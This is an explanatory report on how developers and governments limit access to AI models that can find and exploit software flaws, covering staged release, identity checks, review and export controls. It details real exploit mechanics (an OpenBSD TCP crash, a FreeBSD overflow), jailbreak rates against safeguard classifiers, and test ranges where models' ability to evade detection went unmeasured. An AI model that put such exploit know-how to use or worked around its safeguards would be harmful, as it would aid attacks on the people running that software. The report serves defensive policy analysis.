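# Limiting access to AI models that can hack: staged release, identity checks and export controls

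## What cyber-capable models can do, and where access can be limited

A cyber-capable model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can find or exploit flaws in software at or near the level of a skilled professional. Such models became a public policy issue in 2026, when systems from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI began to find serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers, some of which specialists had missed for decades. The same model can help maintainers repair that software and help criminals or hostile governments break into it.

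Developers and governments have tried four ways of keeping AI hacking abilities from attackers while letting defenders use them. A developer can release a model in stages, starting with a small chosen group, or reserve its fuller abilities for users who prove their identity and purpose. A government can review a model before its release, or require a licence before the model is sent abroad or shared with foreign persons. Some people oppose all four and argue that access should be general.

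### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, to find a zero-day in OpenBSD in early 2026. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and it runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The staff put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain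 an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test their suspicions and reported what they found. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the worst one cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

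The 27-year-old flaw was in how OpenBSD handled TCP, the protocol computers use to acknowledge the data they receive from each other. A receiver may acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start. The missing check was harmless by itself, but if a single acknowledgement both deleted the only gap on the list and added a new one, the system wrote to an invalid memory address and crashed. For this to happen, the start of the range had to be at or below one number and also above a higher one, which was possible because the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around. OpenBSD decided whether *a* came before *b* by computing *a* − *b* as a signed integer and checking whether the result was negative, which works only while the two are within 2³¹ of each other. An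 attacker could make both comparisons true by putting the start about 2³¹ away.

The exploit was therefore a few packets of data, which could crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP but not take it over. Anthropic told the maintainers privately, a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder informs the software's maker and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's deadline is at most 90 plus 45 days after the report. OpenBSD issued its patch on 25 March 2026, and Anthropic described the flaw in public on 7 April. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) traced the change in OpenBSD's code history and found a new check on the start of the range, surrounded by lines about 27 years old. OpenBSD machines remain vulnerable to the crash until the people who run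 them install the patch.

At some of these steps, a model helps one side more than the other. In the search for a flaw, it helps whoever runs it first. Reporting flaws is slower because people have to do much of the work. Anthropic hired outside professionals to check its most serious reports before sending them to maintainers, who by April had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Willison recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was by then spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them very good.

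Publishing a patch then gives attackers a new opening, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and machines without the patch remain exposed. To test how far a model shortens that work, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would turn an ordinary user into the machine's administrator. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Defenders can have a model draft and test repairs, but they still have to install them across an organisation (a later section covers how fast that happens). Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026,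 *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### Why the same request serves both sides

If a developer let a model find flaws but forbade it to write exploits, defenders would lose a way to learn how serious a flaw is. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the code that shares files over a network. The code copied data from an incoming packet into a buffer with room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400. An engineer reading the source would have expected a standard defence, a marker value next to the buffer that reveals an overflow, to stop any attack. The compiler had left the marker out because the setting in use protects only buffers of text characters, and this one held integers. Carlini and colleagues write that they noticed this only by trying to exploit the flaw. The finished exploit gave anyone on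 the internet full control of the server.

They asked the model, in effect, to write exploits so that they could report the most severe bugs first. An attacker could send the same request. The two users differ in whether they have permission to test the software and in what they do with the answer, but the conversation may not reveal either. Training the skill out of the model would not be easy either, because Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at exploiting flaws to the same general gains in coding and reasoning that made it better at patching them.

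### What the models can do

The April results showed a jump in hacking ability. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, grading the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of what the program did next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. However, while several thousand scans of the Linux kernel turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, the model could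 not get past the kernel's layered defences to exploit any of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently tested Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. The first range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. AISI reported that by May a newer version was finishing it in 6 of 10 attempts and had solved a second range in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with a foothold inside.

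Those figures are already out of date. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in Firefox and Chrome in June but could not produce a working one. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, could produce one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates that model "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

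Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Astra also did far better than Sol on that test, and it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that were not part of the test. In work led by human experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

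*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model had a perfect average score on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's more confident account, though the two companies may have had different targets in mind, since "hardened" has no agreed measure.

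*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports results from AISI's latest range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, and unlike the earlier ranges it had no weak route planted for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, solved it in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. AISI concluded that the results support the "Critical" rating.

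Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which AISI's test network differed from a real one. No security team was monitoring it, so the test doesn't show whether the model would escape detection. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, much as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Irregular's figures suggest that the lack of monitoring matters, because evasion was the only skill it measured that barely improved between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, rising from 51% to 52%. However, AISI regards its result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

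Actual attacks look less exotic so far. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The number of repairs has risen too. The NCSC's chief executive said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

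### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

AISI ran its Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards off. Ordinary OpenAI customers do not get the models in that form, and the difference depends on where the model runs.

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. AISI, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. Any limit on weights therefore has to be in place before they leave the developer. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber skill.

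With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer sends requests over the internet. The provider can then refuse a request, watch for patterns of misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, trains the model to turn down harmful requests, runs separate classifiers to detect misuse, and searches past activity for abuse that the training and classifiers missed. It also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

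Users try to get past these layers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the first layer, leaving the other layers to stop it. OpenAI also warned customers before the launch that its checks would sometimes halt legitimate defensive work.

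A third arrangement is hosted access with relaxed safeguards. The weights stay on the server and the provider can still monitor use, but approved customers meet fewer refusals. OpenAI runs such a programme, called Daybreak, and also uses it to offer a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces a similar programme, which since October has had three tiers of access for security professionals. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra reflect Daybreak access, so they overstate the capability available to an anonymous user but are close to what an approved customer gets. An attacker who obtains an approved customer's login gets the same capability.

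### The four tools and general access

Developers control staged release and verified access, which means checking users' identity and purpose. The government took a larger role in June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at first to customers whom officials had cleared. An export control is a rule that requires a licence to send an item or release technology abroad or to foreign persons. The Commerce Department had meanwhile used one to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its models. Roytburg and Nolan report that Anthropic disputed the department's order but had to take the models offline. Several of these tools can apply to a single model at once, and the table describes each in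 its simplest form.

| Tool | Who decides | What they withhold | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | The whole model | Everyone outside a chosen group of partners | Until the developer widens access |
| Verified access | The developer, customer by customer | Help that the ordinary safeguards block | Users who have not proved their identity and purpose | Until the user passes the check |
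| Government review before release | Officials, so far with the developer's agreement | General release of the model | Everyone except the reviewers and any customers they clear | Up to 30 days under the June 2026 order |
| Export control | In the US, the Commerce Department | The weights, or use of the hosted model | Foreign places and persons, including foreigners inside the country | Until officials grant a licence or lift the rule |
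| General access | The developer | Only what the ordinary safeguards block; with open weights, nothing | No particular group | Not applicable |

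## The case for staged release by the developer

The case for staged release starts from a prediction that attackers will soon have the same capability whatever any one developer does. Anthropic wrote that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" when it launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models of that class, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that is right, a developer that withholds its model from everyone protects nobody for long, because the flaws stay in the software until someone else's model finds them.

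The second premise is that defenders can fix many flaws in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues base their argument on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs until something crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws at first, but defenders now run them routinely on important open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, since a maintainer can run one on new code before shipping it. They also think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly, and staged release is meant to reduce that risk during the transition.

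Third, only the developer can act in time. Before release, it is the only party that holds the model and often the only one that knows roughly what the model can do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal from ten months before Glasswing, calls early access the developer's main tool at this stage and suggests an agreed 90-day window for major software makers to search their own systems. Governments were slower in 2026. President Trump's order came in June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

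Staged release resembles coordinated disclosure, which security researchers already accept for individual flaws, but it applies to the tool that finds the flaws. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, likens Anthropic's restriction to coordinated disclosure.

### The head-start inequality

Take one flaw on one machine. Let *H* be the head start, the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to an equal one. Let *F* be the time defenders need to find the flaw, *R* the time to write and test a repair, and *I* the time until the machine's owner installs it. The machine is safe from the new capability if

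*H* > *F* + *R* + *I*.

If the right-hand side is larger, the machine stays open to attack for the difference between the two sides, assuming attackers strike as soon as they can. Without staged release, it would have stayed open for the whole of *F* + *R* + *I*, so even a short head start helps somewhat. However, the developer controls only part of *H*, because the head start ends when the developer releases the model generally, a rival's model catches up or someone steals access, whichever happens first.

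Across many flaws and machines, the benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders find and how many machines get the fixes before it ends. Suppose, using invented figures, that defenders find 60% of the serious flaws and the fixes reach 70% of the affected machines in that time. This removes 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the exposure. Of the remaining 58%, 40 points come from flaws that defenders did not find and 18 from machines without the fix. Those 18 points may be worse than before, because the published patch shows attackers where to look. A better model does not make up for slow installation. If defenders found 90% of the flaws but fixes reached only 30% of machines, they would remove just 27% of the exposure. This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally dangerous and that attackers would eventually have found every one.

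*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version as a game. The developer first chooses how many weeks the defender will have sole access to the new model. The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which about 11% of machines install each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the shipped patch. Each step's chance of success in a given week depends on which model the player has, and a step with chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

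Mythos Preview has an estimated weekly chance of 0.31 of finding a flaw, 0.26 of writing an exploit, 0.31 of writing a patch and 0.37 of testing it. For the older Opus 4.6, the chances are 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. The following times are the sums of the average waits for a single flaw, with one week for shipping and without the route through the patch.

| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender ships the patch |
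|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks because the defender has more steps to get through. Withholding it from both keeps the lead at about a week and a half, as in the first row. The patch comes out first only in the third row, and even then most machines still have to install it.

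In the full game with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate general release. With one flaw, it was about 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates for four successive pairs of models, some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

Those numbers call for caution because the weekly chances came from five "experts" who were all GPT-5.1 playing different roles and reading benchmark results, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves. The game also has only one developer, so no rival can cut the head start short. This is a weakness because the argument for staging starts from the claim that rivals will catch up. The table still shows why the order of access could matter more than the overall level of capability.

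### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI introduced the practice in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and had nothing to do with hacking. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear of malicious uses and release a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

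OpenAI first released a small version of GPT-2, 8% of the full size. In May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched from withholding the full model to a "staged release" and put out a version about a quarter of the full size. A half-size version followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Universities studied the larger versions under partnership agreements. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the half-size model, could still change its plan.

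The head start was short. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had also replicated it. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) says the company finished its staged release anyway to give others a full test case.

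GPT-2 therefore supports the premise that capability spreads, at least when the model is cheap to copy. It is poor evidence on whether a head start helps defenders fix weaknesses, because no software patch could protect against machine-written text. OpenAI was also publishing the model's weights, so it could delay a stage of the release but not reverse it. Anthropic could withdraw access to Mythos Preview because it hosts the model itself.

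### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

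The partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security bodies through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects depend heavily on volunteers. The partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

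On 2 June the programme grew from about 50 to about 200 organisations. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, as well as hardware makers. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

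A week later Anthropic added a rule that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a staff member looked at it. In October, Glasswing's members moved into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the next section describes.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

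The monitoring rule came with a new form of staged release. On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had its cyber abilities blocked, and Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had those blocks lifted. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced, which was 40% of what Mythos Preview cost.

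Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the conversation for risky requests and answers. When they detect cybersecurity work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

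Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose which requests to block. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who finds a small gap in the classifiers should get only answers within that margin and gain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which meant refusing more legitimate work.

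So an ordinary user still gets help with security, but from a weaker model, without the extra capability that Mythos 5 has over Opus 4.8. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 38.1 for Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks and says that Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performs much like Opus 4.8.

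All this depends on the classifiers resisting jailbreaks. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful help, and did not find one. AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and difficult that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale. Three days after the launch, the government's export order took both models offline, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier.

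The pairing lets a developer release a model's abilities one at a time. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot prompt Mythos 5 itself, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic went further with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a date reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It let the general public use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but still sent requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to its Opus models.

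Partners therefore had the flaw-finding ability for nearly five months after Glasswing's launch before the public got it, and the public still does not have the exploit-writing ability. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works in the same way, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, thought much of the April announcement was marketing. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he called it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The model had found one vulnerability in curl, and he saw no evidence that it was much better than the tools he already had. He had signed up for access through Glasswing and waited weeks, but never got it.

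The speed of the general release also looks odd. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. Fable 5 came out seven days later, after a month in which Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards. The release is partly consistent with the 2 June statement, because the hard problem was to build safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5 launched with strong but imprecise ones. But Anthropic must have known by 2 June that it was close to a release, and readers of its statement would not have guessed that.

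Anthropic has the stronger argument about the model's capability. Stenberg counted the flaws the model found in one program, curl. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried about the model's skill at turning flaws into exploits and joining them into complete attacks, which Stenberg's count does not measure. More relevant evidence comes from AISI, which had no product to sell. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on attacks that take many steps.

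Anthropic's claims about severity have held up less well. In April its outside reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. By 22 May, 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical had been checked, nearly all by independent security firms. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical. In April Anthropic had also published hashes, short fingerprints computed from documents it was keeping secret, so that outsiders could check some of its other claims later. Once a flaw has a fix and Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compare it with its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw was serious.

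Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he still thought the caution was justified. He seems right. Anthropic gained publicity from the restriction but also gave up two months of general sales. The evidence of what the model could do comes from the tests, not from either of these effects.

### Does the developer pick its own winners?

A developer that chooses who gets a model first gives some businesses an advantage over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors had to use weaker models. Selective access also earns the developer money while keeping the riskiest abilities from the general public.

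Mosk also notes that all the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States, and that Anthropic's terms already excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. After the launch, the number of vulnerabilities the favoured firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the number disclosed by excluded Chinese and Russian firms. The excluded companies include Huawei and Lenovo, which have customers outside China.

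Independent researchers, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws in other companies' software, had no access either. Mosk found that those who had previously worked only on code from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. They were just as likely to remain active. Because they moved to code that Mythos had not reached, some of the benefit spread beyond the chosen group. Still, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) is right to count the time that defenders need to obtain an adequate substitute, since staging delays excluded defenders as well as attackers.

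Supporters of staged release reply that when only a few dozen organisations get access, starting with those whose code runs on the most machines reduces exposure the most. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including competitors. This is a good argument for including operating-system makers, but a weaker one for including a bank, or a security vendor that uses the model to improve a product it sells.

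Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and it does not claim that it can keep choosing partners one by one. In April it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over work like Glasswing. After the June export order, it asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. For now, Anthropic still selects the partners, in consultation with the US government. It has not named the 40 or so additional organisations from April or the 150 from June, so outsiders cannot check how well they fit its criteria. Publishing the list would allow that check but would also show attackers whose logins are worth stealing.

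## The case for checking who the user is

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need these tools, which is too many for any developer to choose by hand. Supporters of verified access would let anyone apply and have the developer decide based on evidence about the applicant and the work, regardless of how long the model has been out.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing's launch, makes the fullest argument for checking who the user is. OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. It was then expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

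Checking the user also helps with requests that look the same from a defender and an attacker. Filters based only on a request's wording often refuse both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A developer that knows who the user is has more information for deciding whether to allow a request. If the user lied, the developer also has a name, a signed statement and a log of requests.

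A little algebra shows why the checks should get stricter as the capability grows. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is an attacker, *B* the benefit if a defender gets access and *L* the loss if an attacker does. On average, granting access does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If an attacker could do nine times as much harm as a defender could do good, the developer needs to be 90% sure of the applicant. If the ratio is 999, it needs to be 99.9% sure. An identity document might justify the lower figure but hardly the higher one, so it makes sense to have several tiers. *L* counts only the harm beyond what the attacker could do with other models, so it falls as rivals catch up. The release date therefore still matters somewhat, and a developer can both wait, which lowers *L*, and check users, which lowers *p*.

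### Differential access

The theory behind these programmes is differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The 2025 proposal that suggested a 90-day window for software makers describes three levels of access. For low-risk abilities, the developer promotes access, perhaps by publishing the model or subsidising defenders who adopt it. For riskier ones, it manages access by running know-your-customer checks and controlling which abilities each user gets. For the most dangerous, it denies access by default and admits only a few defenders, whom it vets rigorously and monitors constantly.

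Under the proposal, a defender's access depends on how much others rely on it and on its maturity, meaning whether it has the skill to use the model and the security to protect it from theft. A large software supplier usually does well on both. A hospital may be just as critical but have hardly any security staff to use the model or protect its login. The proposal would therefore reach many weaker organisations through others, such as the security firms that serve them. At the most restrictive level of access, the model's operator could run simulated attacks for them as a service.

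This is sensible, but it means the organisations with the worst security get the least direct access. The proposal also accepts that if attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, defenders whom every developer has turned away will have weaker tools than the attackers.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, and a few organisations could join an invitation-only level with more permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious requests from everyone else to the older, less capable GPT-5.2.

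In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) names 17 companies that had joined the wider programme, including eight banks and investment firms. Five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners, so the open application process had not yet produced a very different set of prominent participants.

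OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much the models' answers depended on the user's level of access. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into OpenAI's test machine and retrieved its system details. OpenAI meant the Cyber model to refuse fewer such requests than GPT-5.5, without being much more skilled.

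On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the Daybreak name. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and includes the specialised Cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models answer advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, answered 95.0%.

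So Blue removes obstacles to everyday defensive work but restricts attack techniques almost as much as before, while Red allows nearly all of them. In one example published by OpenAI, a user requests the full code for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome, which can keep a user logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief would want the same tool, and at this level the protection comes mainly from the checks on the user.

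OpenAI has since tied the tiers to particular models. The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
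| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue users get relaxed safeguards only on the less capable models, and OpenAI says it is working to relax them for Blue users on Astra too. The verification scheme therefore includes a staged release. In August OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply, though some still have access as an exception. In May OpenAI had expected access to broaden as its checks improved, but it has narrowed for independent researchers.

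### Documents, hardware keys and contracts

An individual applying for Daybreak has to be at least 18 and show a government identity document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona runs the check and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. An organisation has to describe its security work and the systems it will use, and the person applying on its behalf also has to show identification. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and users then have to turn it on for their requests.

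An identity check at sign-up does not prove who is using the account later. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy or obtain through a fake login page. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. In addition, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

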